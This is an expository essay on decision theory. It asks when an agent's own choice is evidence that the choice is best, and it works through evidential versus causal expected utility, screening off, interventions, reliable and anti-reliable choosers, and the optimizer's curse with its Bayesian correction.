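# Whether One's Own Choice Is Evidence That It Is the Best Option

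## What it means for a choice to be evidence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure about facts that matter to the choice. Her evidence about those facts usually comes from the world around her, but her own choice can also be evidence. Decision theorists disagree about whether and how she should use it.

Suppose a driver who usually picks the better road at unfamiliar forks notices that she is about to go left. A passenger who knows her record and sees her signal left has some reason to think the left road is better. The driver knows her record too, but it is hard to see how it could help her choose, because it would support the right road just as strongly if she were about to go right.

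### States, options and expected utility

A decision problem has options, which the agent chooses between, and states, which are the ways the world might be for all she knows. An option and a state together fix an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much she values that outcome. In a textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Each cell below gives the outcome's utility and, in brackets, the probability of passing or failing if she takes that row's option.

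| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 (0.9) | −8 (0.1) |
| Does not study | 5 (0.2) | −2 (0.8) |

The bracketed figures are conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S given an option A, written P(S | A), is the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability that A is true. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

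So the student should study, at least if studying is what raises her chance of passing. But the same pass rates, 90% for those who study and 20% for those who don't, could also arise if last-minute study had no effect on the mark. Diligent students might study on the last evening but pass because of what they learned months before. In that case, her earlier work would already have settled whether she will pass, and studying that evening would only be a sign of that work.

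### V, U and lift

Decision theorists have two notions of expected utility, which agree about the student if study works and disagree if it is only a sign. Let K stand for a full description of the facts that the choice cannot affect, and let u(A, K) be the utility that the agent expects from doing A when K holds, averaged over whatever A might then bring about. The two quantities are:

V(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K | A) × u(A, K)

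U(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × u(A, K)

V is evidential expected utility and U is causal expected utility, and they differ only in how they weight K. Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that conditioning on an act brings in information both about what the act would cause and about what is merely correlated with it. U keeps the causal information, inside u(A, K), and leaves the probability of everything else unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 used V for the news value of an act and U for its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals.

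Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest V. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she chooses the option with the highest U.

Schwarz connects the two quantities with two ways of supposing something. If we suppose that Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something prevented Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. But if Germany had acquired them, Hitler would probably have used them. V uses the first kind of supposition, in which we add something to what we already believe and work out what else must be true. U uses the second, in which we hold history fixed up to the relevant moment, change one thing and let events run forward.

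For the student whose study is only a sign, U depends on her current probability of passing. That probability depends on her act credence, which is the probability she gives, while still deliberating, to choosing a particular option. Suppose she gives studying a probability of 0.5. Her probability of passing is then 0.55, midway between 0.9 and 0.2, and she uses that figure for both rows. This gives U = 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−8) = −3.05 for studying and U = 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.85 for not studying.

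| | V | U | V − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 0.1 | −3.05 | 3.15 |
| Does not study | −0.6 | 1.85 | −2.45 |

The last column gives each option's lift, V(A) minus U(A), which is how much the option's expected utility changes when the agent treats choosing it as evidence. If studying did cause passing and were evidence of nothing else, V and U would be equal and both lifts would be zero.

Lift makes it possible to state exactly when the driver's evidence about herself is idle. Write L(A) for the lift of A, so that V(A) = U(A) + L(A). Then for any two options A and B:

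V(A) − V(B) = [U(A) + L(A)] − [U(B) + L(B)]

= [U(A) − U(B)] + [L(A) − L(B)]

If A and B have the same lift, the last bracket is zero and the gap between A and B is the same in V as in U. When this holds for every pair of options, the evidence cancels out, however large the lifts are. Unequal lifts change the ranking only if the difference between them outweighs the gap in U. The student's lifts differ by 5.6 in favor of studying, and her options differ in U by 4.9 the other way, so studying ranks higher on V by 0.7.

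### What the choice is evidence of

We learn little from knowing that a choice is evidence unless we also know what it is evidence of. The driver's left turn, for example, might have several explanations.

Perhaps she saw a map years ago, and a faint memory of it influences her choice without her noticing. Then her turning left makes it more likely that left is the shorter road. Her choice is evidence about which option is best, that is, about the difference between u(left, K) and u(right, K).

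Or perhaps she tends to turn left when she is tired, and when she is tired she drives slowly on any road. Turning left is then evidence that she will arrive late whichever way she goes. She learns something about how good her situation is, but nothing about which road is shorter. Gallow emphasizes this distinction between news about what the world has already provided and news about how much an act would improve on it.

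A choice can also be evidence about what kind of agent someone is. If people who dislike motorways tend to go left, a left turn is good evidence about the driver's temperament. It usually isn't evidence about which road is better, because her temperament doesn't affect the roads. But MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an agent who learns about herself may also learn how others see her and how similar agents behave. Suppose a thousand drivers with her temperament reached the fork ten minutes ago. Her going left suggests that they did too, and so that the left road is jammed. Her choice is then evidence against the left road being the best option.

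A choice can be strong evidence about one question and no evidence about another. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put money in a box or left it empty, depending on the choice it predicted. The choice is strong evidence of whether the box contains money, but no evidence about which option pays more given the contents.

### Hidden factors and screening off

In several of these examples a hidden factor lies behind both the choice and something the agent cares about. A causal graph is a way of drawing this. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second, relative to the variables in the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has an example with three nodes and a full set of numbers. A woman called Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency (K). It makes her likely to eat a banana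 (B), and it also makes her likely to get a migraine (M). Bananas have no effect on her migraines:

B ← K → M

She has the deficiency on 20% of days and cannot feel it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. For her, eating a banana has a value of 1 and a migraine has a value of −20.

Before she chooses, her probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Given that she eats a banana, her probability of having the deficiency rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, which raises her probability of a migraine to about 0.65. Given that she abstains, her probability of a migraine falls to about 0.12. Eating therefore has a V of about −12.1, and abstaining about −2.4. U uses 0.26 for both options, which gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining. The lifts are far from equal, at about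 −7.9 for eating and +2.8 for abstaining.

These lifts average to zero when weighted by how often Cheryl makes each choice. She eats a banana on 26% of days, and 0.26 × (−7.9) + 0.74 × 2.8 is zero, apart from rounding. This must happen whenever the hidden factor adds or subtracts the same amount of utility for every option, because her present expectation about that factor is the weighted average of what she would expect after each choice. If some choices are good news about her situation, others must be bad news. So evidence that is purely about her situation can be equal across the options she might take only if it is zero for all of them. Evidence about which option is best doesn't have this constraint. Both of the driver's roads can have a positive lift, because each looks better supposing that she, with her record, picks it.

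Suppose now that Cheryl takes a blood test and learns that she has the deficiency. Her probability of a migraine is then 0.9 whether or not she eats the banana. The deficiency screens off her choice from the migraine, meaning that once she knows she has the deficiency, her choice gives no further information about whether she will get a migraine, and both lifts drop to zero.

Screening off also explains why the same act can be evidence for one person and not for another. An older version of Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes two buttons labelled "dark" and "blonde". A player who presses the button that matches her hair wins a million if her hair is blonde and a thousand if it is dark. For someone who sees only which button she presses, her choice is excellent evidence of her hair colour and so of her prize. If she has looked in a mirror, she already knows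 her hair colour and learns nothing about it from her choice.

### Observing and intervening

Cheryl's 0.65 is the probability of a migraine given the observation that she eats a banana in the normal course of things. We can also ask how likely a migraine would be if something outside the graph made her eat one. This is called an intervention, written do(B), and it sets a variable while overriding its usual causes.

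The familiar model of an intervention is a controlled trial. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take some substance have less of a certain disease because health-conscious people both take the substance and exercise. Among people who decide for themselves, taking it is a sign of good health. In a trial, where the experimenters decide who takes it, the correlation should vanish. On the graph, an intervention deletes the arrows that lead into the variable. Without the arrow from K to B, P(M | do(B)) is 0.26 whether Cheryl eats or abstains, which is the figure used in U. In MacDermott and colleagues' formulation, EDT uses the expected utility given the act, and CDT uses the expected utility given do(act).

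Statistics alone can't determine the second quantity. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) stress in *Causal Inference*, an introduction to the field, that reasoning about interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations. Cheryl's probabilities fit the graph above, but they fit B → K → M equally well. In that graph, bananas cause the deficiency and the deficiency causes migraines. No record of her bananas, potassium and headaches, however long, could distinguish the two graphs. If the second is correct, making her eat a banana would raise the probability of a migraine to 0.65. U would then equal V, and the lifts of −7.9 and +2.8 would disappear, even though the data are the same.

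Whether a free choice is an intervention is disputed. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that CDT is best understood in terms of interventions, and Hitchcock (2016) develops the idea. If Cheryl believed that her decision this morning was not affected by her potassium, she would drop the arrow from K to B, and V and U would coincide for her. But Schwarz objects that "intervention" is a technical term. An agent could still face a decision even if her dispositions fully determined what she did and no outside influence could set the act independently of them. Stern adds in *The Chances of Choices* that an agent's beliefs need not treat even a genuine intervention as independent of everything it doesn't cause, for instance when she has "exotic" evidence about something causally downstream.

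Uncertainty about the chances can have the same effect, as an example in Schwarz's post shows. An agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, an intervention and a good outcome each have a chance of 0.9; on the second, each has a chance of 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent under both hypotheses. Yet if she learns that the intervention has occurred, her probability for the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her probability for the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even though the intervention has no effect on the outcome. The formula for U avoids this problem by including the causal hypotheses among the facts K that the choice cannot affect, and keeping each at its present probability.

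## A reliable chooser with two options

The driver at the fork has a good record, yet it seems useless to her. The reasoning behind that impression has four steps:

1. She tends to choose the better road.
2. So her choosing left is evidence that left is better.
3. In the same way, her choosing right is evidence that right is better.
4. So the evidence cancels, and she can ignore it.

Step 3 follows from step 2. But step 1 isn't enough to establish step 2, and step 4 is false for most drivers, including some very good ones.

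### How strong the evidence is

We can check this with three numbers. Let q be the probability that left is better, given everything the driver has taken into account so far. One of the roads is better, so the probability that right is better is 1 − q. Let a be the probability that she goes left if left is better, and b the probability that she goes right if right is better.

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If left is better, the driver goes left with chance a. If right is better, she goes left only by mistake, with chance 1 − b.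 This gives:

Odds that left is better, given that she goes left = q/(1 − q) × a/(1 − b)

Odds that right is better, given that she goes right = (1 − q)/q × b/(1 − a)

A choice is evidence for the chosen road when its likelihood ratio is above 1. For both roads, this happens exactly when a + b is more than 1. So if going left is evidence for left, going right is evidence for right.

A good record doesn't guarantee that a + b is more than 1. If a driver goes left at every fork in a region where left is better 80% of the time, she is right 80% of the time. But a is 1 and b is 0, so the likelihood ratio for going left is 1, and a passenger learns nothing about which road is better from seeing her turn left.

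The evidence for the two roads is equally strong when a/(1 − b) = b/(1 − a). Multiplying out gives a(1 − a) = b(1 − b), or equivalently (a − b)(1 − a − b) = 0. So either a = b, meaning she is equally good at recognizing both roads, or a + b = 1, in which case both ratios are 1 and there is no evidence to cancel.

Even equally strong evidence needn't produce equal lifts. Suppose that taking the better road has a utility of 1 and taking the worse road has a utility of 0. U(left) is then q, and V(left) is the probability that left is better given that she goes left. This is qa/P(left), where P(left) = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b) is the overall probability that she goes left. Subtracting q from V(left), and doing the same for right, gives the two lifts:

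L(left) = q(1 − q)(a + b − 1) / P(left)

L(right) = q(1 − q)(a + b − 1) / P(right)

The two lifts differ only in their denominators. If her choice carries any information, the lifts are equal only when she is equally likely to choose either option. Otherwise, the less likely choice has the larger lift.

### When the ranking changes

In each of the following cases the driver is 60% confident that left is better, and a mistake is worth nothing.

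| Reliability and stakes | U(left) | U(right) | V(left) | V(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.8, equal stakes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.857 | 0.727 |
| a = b = 0.8, 100 for a correct left, 130 for a correct right | 60 | 52 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.6, equal stakes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.771 | 0.8 |

With a = b = 0.8, each likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds on left rise from 1.5 to 6, and the odds on right rise from 0.67 to 2.67. If the stakes are equal, left stays ahead, as the more likely road always does when a = b, because both odds grow by the same factor. But the probability rises by 0.257 for left and 0.327 for right, so the gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.2 to 0.13.

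When the stakes are unequal, U and V can rank the two turns in opposite orders. If a correct left turn is worth 100 and a correct right turn is worth 130, left is ahead by 8 on U, but right is ahead by almost 9 on V. The driver's beliefs about the roads and about herself have not changed.

When a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the order changes even with equal stakes. This driver goes right only 30% of the time, and seldom when left is better, so her right turns are stronger evidence than her left turns, with likelihood ratios of 6 and 2.25. In general, left ranks higher on V only if [q/(1 − q)]² is greater than b(1 − b)/[a(1 − a)]. Here the first quantity is 2.25 and the second is about 2.67, so right ranks higher.

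Greater reliability makes these complications worse. Suppose a = b = 0.99, and a correct left turn pays 100 while a correct right turn pays 101. On U, left is worth 60 and right 40.4. On V, left is worth 99.3 and right 99.5. Whichever way the driver turns, her choice is so likely to be correct that, on V, a 1% difference in the prizes outweighs her reasons for preferring left.

At a = b = 1 she never makes a mistake. Whichever road she takes is certain to be the better one, given that she takes it. With equal stakes, V is 1 for both roads whether q is 0.5 or 0.99, so she cannot use V to choose between them. If a correct right turn is worth slightly more than a correct left turn, right has the higher V even when she is 99% confident that left is better. An agent would be in this position if she were certain of her own rationality and took this to mean that she always picks the best option.

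Part of the trouble is with the word "cancel", which applies to pieces of evidence combined in a single calculation. Suppose the driver has two passengers, each right 80% of the time independently of the other, and one says left while the other says right. She multiplies the odds on left by 4 and then by 1/4, which returns them to their original value. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) describes a similar disagreement between two equally reliable people who share the same evidence. It argues that their opposed judgments may cancel, but that the evidence itself can still break the tie. The driver's own two choices don't cancel in this way, because they never both happen. She supposes that she goes left and updates the odds, then starts again from the original odds and supposes that she goes right.

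### Counting the same evidence twice

One objection to these calculations is that they can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the driver gives left a probability of 0.6 because of the signposts and the traffic, and these are also her reasons for going left. If she then raises the probability because she is going left, she counts the signposts and the traffic again.

Weatherson discusses the general form of this problem. An agent judges that p is true on the basis of some evidence E. Call the fact that she has made this judgment J. Anyone who knew that she was rational could treat J as a reason to believe p. But if she adds J to E herself, she seems to be counting E twice, since she made the judgment only because of E. She can avoid this if E screens off J. She can also avoid it if J screens off E, so that her judgment replaces the evidence behind it.

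Double counting can make the driver too confident. Suppose each road is equally likely to be the better one before anyone looks at the signs, the signs point to the better road 80% of the time, and the driver always follows them. Over many forks, her record will be a = b = 0.8. Today the signs point left, so her q is 0.8. If she then multiplies her odds by 4 because of her record, she gets a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. This is too high, because left is better at only 80% of the forks where the signs point left and she follows them.

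Her mistake is to use the wrong a and b. Since q takes account of the signs, a and b must too. Given that the signs point left, she goes left whether or not left is better, so a is 1, b is 0, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A passenger who can't see the signs should still raise his probability that left is better from 0.5 to 0.8 when he sees her turn left, because her record lets him learn indirectly what she already knows.

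So the driver's choice gives her evidence about the roads only if it depends on information that q leaves out. The clearest example is a hunch. A map she no longer remembers might make her 80% likely to choose the better road even after we account for all her conscious reasons. We can then combine a = b = 0.8 with q = 0.6 to get the probabilities of 0.857 and 0.727 without double counting.

Information can also be missing from q when the agent has the evidence but hasn't worked out what it supports. Lasonen Aarnio asks whether someone can learn from another person's opinion when both have the same evidence. It seems they can if the other person has understood the evidence better. The same could hold within one person. A chess player may see the whole board, calculate badly, and still feel drawn to the right move through long practice.

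### What a hunch can tell the driver

Even with a real hunch, it isn't clear that V compares the right things. With the prizes of 100 and 130, if the hunch points left, the probability that left is better is 0.857, so going left is worth 85.7 and going right is worth 0.143 × 130, or 18.6. If the hunch points right, going right is worth 94.5 and going left is worth 27.3. Either way, she should follow the hunch. V compares 85.7 with 94.5, but these are the values of following the hunch in two different situations, and she is only ever in one of them.

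We can also compare what she would earn on average with each way of choosing:

| Way of choosing | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always follow the hunch | 89.6 |
| Always go left | 60 |
| Always go right | 52 |

A driver who went right at every such fork because right has the higher V would earn the least. She would also be misapplying her record, which describes how well she chooses when she follows a hunch. If she follows the calculation instead, she goes right whether or not right is better, so a = 0 and b = 1, and her choice gives no information about which option is better.

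This doesn't refute EDT, because an evidentialist who foresees that the calculation will determine her choice has no reason to use 0.8 for a and b. Without those values, her V figures are 60 and 52, the same as her U figures. If she notices the pull of the hunch before she acts, she can include it in q, and her choice then adds no further evidence. Evidentialists develop this idea in the tickle defense. The evidence in her choice can mislead her only if she lacks the information behind it and overlooks how her calculation would change the way she chooses.

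If judgments replaced the evidence behind them, the cancellation argument would work in one sense, but the driver would have to set aside the signs and rely on her record alone. With equal base rates and a = b = 0.8, each road would then have a 0.8 probability of being the right one, supposing she chose it. The evidence for the two roads would be equal, so she would have no basis for choosing between them.

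Weatherson rejects the view that judgments screen off evidence, and one of his examples uses a chooser whose record is the opposite of the driver's. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) distinguishes an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth particularly well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to go wrong. AE, one of the paper's two writers, usually takes the wrong road when the decision is close. He can't fix this by reversing his first instinct, because his considered judgments tend to be wrong even when he second-guesses himself. In the notation above, a + b is less than 1, so each road is less likely to be the better one if he chooses it. With q = 0.6 and a = b = 0.2, the probability that left is better falls from 0.6 to 0.273 if he goes left, and the probability that right is better falls from 0.4 to 0.143 if he goes right.

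Egan and Elga conclude that AE should suspend judgment about the roads, since any confidence he had in one of them would be evidence against it. Weatherson replies that this follows only if AE's judgment displaces all his other evidence. Suppose someone like AE consults nine experts, who all say left is better, and comes to agree. His agreement is slight evidence against left, but it hardly outweighs the nine experts' testimony, so he can go on believing them. The reply seems right as long as he can still use their testimony after forming his own opinion, and it is hard to see why he couldn't. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, likewise argues that considering oneself an anti-expert is not always irrational, and describes cases in which it makes real people more rational.

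### The options cannot all be good news

Both of the driver's roads can have a positive lift, but they can't both be good news. An option is good news if its V is higher than what the agent expects overall, before she knows which option she will choose. The averaging rule connects the two:

Overall expectation = the sum, over every option A, of P(A) × V(A)

Here P(A) is the agent's act credence for A. An average can't be lower than all the values being averaged, so if some option is good news, another option she might choose must be bad news.

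The rule comes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which defines the desirability of any proposition as an average over the ways it could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey required that no proposition be better than all the ways it could be true, or worse than all of them. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, illustrates this with a picnic that might take place in any of three parks. Someone who prefers Alder Park to Buckeye Park can't be more pleased to hear "Alder or Buckeye" than to hear "Alder", or less pleased than to hear "Buckeye". How pleased she should be depends on how likely each park is, given that the picnic is in one of those two.

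In Schwarz's treatment, a tautology marks the neutral point between what an agent wants and what she doesn't want. For the driver, "I will go left or I will go right" is effectively a tautology. Its desirability is her overall expectation, so she can judge whether taking a given road would be good or bad news by comparing that road's desirability with this expectation.

With a = b = 0.8 and equal stakes, her act credences are 0.56 for left and 0.44 for right. Her overall expectation is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727 = 0.8, which is her chance of choosing the better road. Going left is good news because 0.857 is above this expectation, and going right is bad news because 0.727 is below it. Right still has the larger lift, because U(right) is only 0.4.

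The lifts themselves average 0.288, using the same weights. This is how much the driver's skill raises her chance of finding the better road. She finds it with probability 0.8, while someone who went left at random 56% of the time would find it with probability 0.512. Cheryl's lifts averaged zero because her choice gave information only about her situation.

### A computer best left alone

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deliberating can have act credences, which might seem to limit the averaging rule. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, avoids the dispute and uses the rule to argue against EDT.

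His example is a computer that works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. Its owner has no technical skill and there is no repair shop nearby, so she can either try to fix it herself or leave it alone. She should obviously leave it alone, and she can work this out without precise probabilities from two claims:

- **Claim 1:** Leaving the computer alone will not affect the probability that it works well.
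- **Claim 2:** Interfering with it in any way will lower that probability.

Vassend also models a device that works when two of its parts, U and X, are in the same state. Each part has two possible states, U is about equally likely to be in either, and X usually matches it. If X matches U 90% of the time, for example, the device works with probability 0.9. If the owner forces X into one state, she breaks its connection to U, and the parts match only about half the time. If she goes to see a movie instead, the probability stays at 0.9.

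Both claims are true under the version of CDT that uses interventions, because forcing X into a state deletes the arrow from U to X, and going to the movie leaves the whole graph unchanged.

EDT has to express the claims with conditional probabilities. Let w be the owner's overall probability that the computer works well. Claim 1 becomes P(works | leaves it alone) = w, and Claim 2 becomes P(works | interferes) < w for every way of interfering. By the averaging rule, w is a weighted average of these conditional probabilities. But if one of them equals w and the others are lower, their average is lower than w. This is a contradiction, so Vassend concludes that EDT can't accept both claims.

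He assumes only that the owner's other probabilities are consistent with some set of weights on her acts, a condition he calls Probabilistic Extendability. He doesn't assume that she has act credences. The condition is reasonable. Suppose a student gives herself a 0.2 chance of passing if she studies, a 0.2 chance if she doesn't, and a 0.9 chance overall. No weights could produce that combination, so it is irrational whether or not she has opinions about what she will do.

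Evidentialists often deal with awkward correlations by conditioning on their common cause. Vassend points out that this won't help here, because no common cause produces the conflict.

The proof has a gap. Its last step works only if at least one way of interfering has a weight above zero, and Vassend's premises allow a weight of 1 for leaving the computer alone. The average is then w, and both claims can be true. Conditional probabilities for interfering can still exist in that case, because he treats them as basic instead of defining them by division. So the proof shows only that an owner who accepts both claims in their EDT form must rule out interfering. This result is still a problem for an owner who hasn't made up her mind, which is the usual position of someone deciding what to do.

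One of the three objections Vassend considers is that an evidentialist can add the owner's act to the causal graph, as a variable with an arrow to X, and assign conditional probabilities that match the effects of each act. Leaving the device alone then has the highest V. Vassend grants the calculation, but says the owner needs two probability distributions for it, one for the device by itself and one for the device together with her possible acts. He thinks the difference between them makes sense only in causal terms. And if evidentialists could choose their conditional probabilities however they liked, they could copy the causal answer in every problem, and EDT would no longer differ from CDT.

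Another objection is that evidentialists should reject Claim 1 and say that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. This is consistent with Claim 2, and it gives the right advice. Vassend replies that this view has an odd consequence. Suppose the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, so that the natural probability of a week without trouble is 2/3. If the owner might interfere, an evidentialist can't use 2/3 as the overall probability. If there is a 10% chance that she interferes, and interfering would lower the probability to 1/3, the overall probability is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63. Her estimate of whether the computer will work therefore depends on how likely she thinks she is to interfere, even if she only wants to know how well the machine works.

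This seems a minor drawback. Presumably the owner left the computer alone during the weeks she observed it, so her record is direct evidence for the probability that it works if she leaves it alone. She can set that conditional probability at 2/3 without any causal theory. And if she thinks she might tamper with it next week, she ought to be a little less than 2/3 confident that next week will go well. Claim 1 sounds obvious because we compare leaving the computer alone with its past behavior. The EDT version compares leaving it alone with an average that includes the possibility of tampering, and on that comparison leaving it alone should be good news.

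The remaining objection is that EDT is only a theory of which acts are rational, so it doesn't need to take a position on either claim. Vassend answers that people often can't calculate expected utilities and have to rely on inferences like the owner's, so a complete theory should explain why those inferences are good. He adds that EDT needs an account of which conditional probabilities an agent may use, and that EDT treats an agent's acts as entangled with the events she is thinking about. The demand for an account is fair, but the owner's record of undisturbed weeks seems to be just the kind of evidence an evidentialist can use.

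The example also doesn't separate V from U. The owner's decision is not evidence about the computer's present condition, so both options have a lift of zero. If a week without trouble is worth 1, V and U are both 2/3 for leaving the computer alone and 1/3 for interfering. Someone who uses U with a single probability function will also have an overall expectation of 0.63. Vassend's argument supports keeping separate probabilities for the undisturbed computer, which the interventionist form of CDT provides. He suggests that interventionists overlooked this advantage because many of them treat every decision as an intervention, although deciding not to intervene is also a decision.

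## Choosing the option with the highest estimate

The driver's choice gave her evidence about the roads only if it drew on information that her probabilities left out, such as a hunch. A manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate relies only on numbers she already has. Even so, her choice of a project is evidence that its estimate was too high.

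This is true even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero for a project of any given true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. In its simplest example, three projects are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of the manager's expectations by 0.85 on average.

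The disappointment shrinks if the projects' true values differ. The table gives results for three projects whose true values are a fixed distance apart. The results come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, because an error in their original simulation had greatly understated the disappointment, putting it at 0.22 for a distance of 1.

| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best project |
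|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a distance of 1, the manager picks the best project almost three times in four, but she still expects too much of the project she picks.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

To prove this, let B be the project with the highest true value. The highest estimate is always at least as high as B's estimate, which on average equals B's true value. So the highest estimate is on average at least B's true value, and the project the manager picks can't be worth more than B. The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true value of the project picked, and strictly higher if there is any chance that another project's estimate will exceed B's.

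*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The bias grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless projects, the expected disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the errors, a figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook.

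### The correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the manager believed about projects of that kind before she made the estimate. Suppose her prior for a project's true value is normal with mean m and variance s², and the estimate x equals the true value plus normal noise with variance n². By Bayes' theorem, her new distribution for the true value is also normal. Its mean is an average of m and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

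Corrected estimate = (m/s² + x/n²) / (1/s² + 1/n²) = m + r(x − m), where r = s²/(s² + n²)

So the estimate shrinks towards the prior mean by the factor r. If the noise is small compared with the spread of true values, r is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the noise is large, r is close to 0 and the manager should mostly ignore the estimate.

Take two projects, each with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 5, and with estimates of 10 and 8.

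| Noise (standard deviation) | Factor r | Estimates | Corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 and 8 | 5 and 4 |
| 10 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.862 | 10 and 8 | 2 and 6.9 |

With equal noise, the correction lowers the first project's estimate by 5 and the second's by 4. The first project stays ahead because both estimates shrink in the same proportion. With unequal noise, the second project moves ahead, and the first would need an estimate of about 34.5 to tie with it.

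The correction never changes the ranking if all the projects have the same prior mean and the same ratio of noise to prior spread. Equal noise alone isn't enough. If the second project's prior mean were 4 instead of 0, the estimates of 10 and 8 would become 5 and 6, even with noise of 5 on both.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programs whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" programs and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. When the evaluator chose the program with the highest raw estimate, it picked a speculative one 93% of the time, although the grounded program with the highest estimate was usually better. After the correction, with factors of 0.8 for grounded programs and 0.2 for speculative ones, the evaluator picked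 a grounded program 90% of the time. It chose the better of the two groups' top programs about 75% of the time.

The evaluator doesn't know the factors, because she sees only estimates that mix real differences with errors. One way around this is a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the whole set of projects. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that both Smith and Winkler's paper and one he co-wrote a year later used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If the estimates have a variance of 50 and the noise is known to account for 25, the true values must account for the other 25. This method doesn't help much if the size of the noise is itself a guess. titotal adds that errors shared between projects make the curse smaller, so a correction that treats the errors as independent is too large.

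*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to value the selected winner accurately or to minimize regret. A manager whose estimates are equally noisy can skip the correction when she chooses an option, but she needs it when she sets the budget.

### What the choice adds to the estimates

The manager should lower her estimate when she sees it, but she doesn't need to lower it again when she picks the project. The corrected estimate is already the average true value of projects with that prior and that raw estimate. Her choice depends only on the estimates, so it is no further evidence about the true values once she has them, and both options have a lift of zero. Provided her prior is right, she doesn't need to shrink the estimate further because she looked at 30 projects instead of two.

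An assistant who hears which project she picked, but hasn't seen the estimates, does learn something. Suppose she picks the project with the higher raw estimate, and the noise is 10 on the first project and 2 on the second. The gap between the two estimates has a variance of 154, the sum of the variances of the two true values (25 each) and the two errors (100 and 4). When the assistant hears that she picked the first project, he raises his expectations of its true value and its error, each by 0.798 × its own variance/√154. The same formula applies to the second project if she picked that one.

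| Project picked | Average estimate | Average true value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (noise 10) | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Second (noise 2) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Her choice is therefore evidence that the project is good, but it is equally strong evidence whichever project she picks, so for the assistant this part cancels. Her choice is also evidence of error in her estimate, and the two options differ greatly in this respect. If she ranked the projects by corrected estimates instead, the average true value of her picks would rise from 1.6 to about 2.1.

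### How people judge what they choose

People don't seem to make this correction unprompted. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, reports four studies with students and managers. In one, described in the Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants saw the listing sheets of six houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most and estimated its price. They overestimated the price significantly, compared with estimates of single houses that the researchers assigned at random. In other tasks, participants estimated job candidates' scores or the money in jars. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, people's estimates were generally unbiased when they judged options one at a time.

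The overestimation grew when the true values were close together, when the options were more uncertain and when there were more of them, as the statistical argument predicts. Overestimation caused by a wish to feel good about one's decision wouldn't obviously depend on the number of houses, and in a further experiment people already overestimated the houses they later chose before choosing them.

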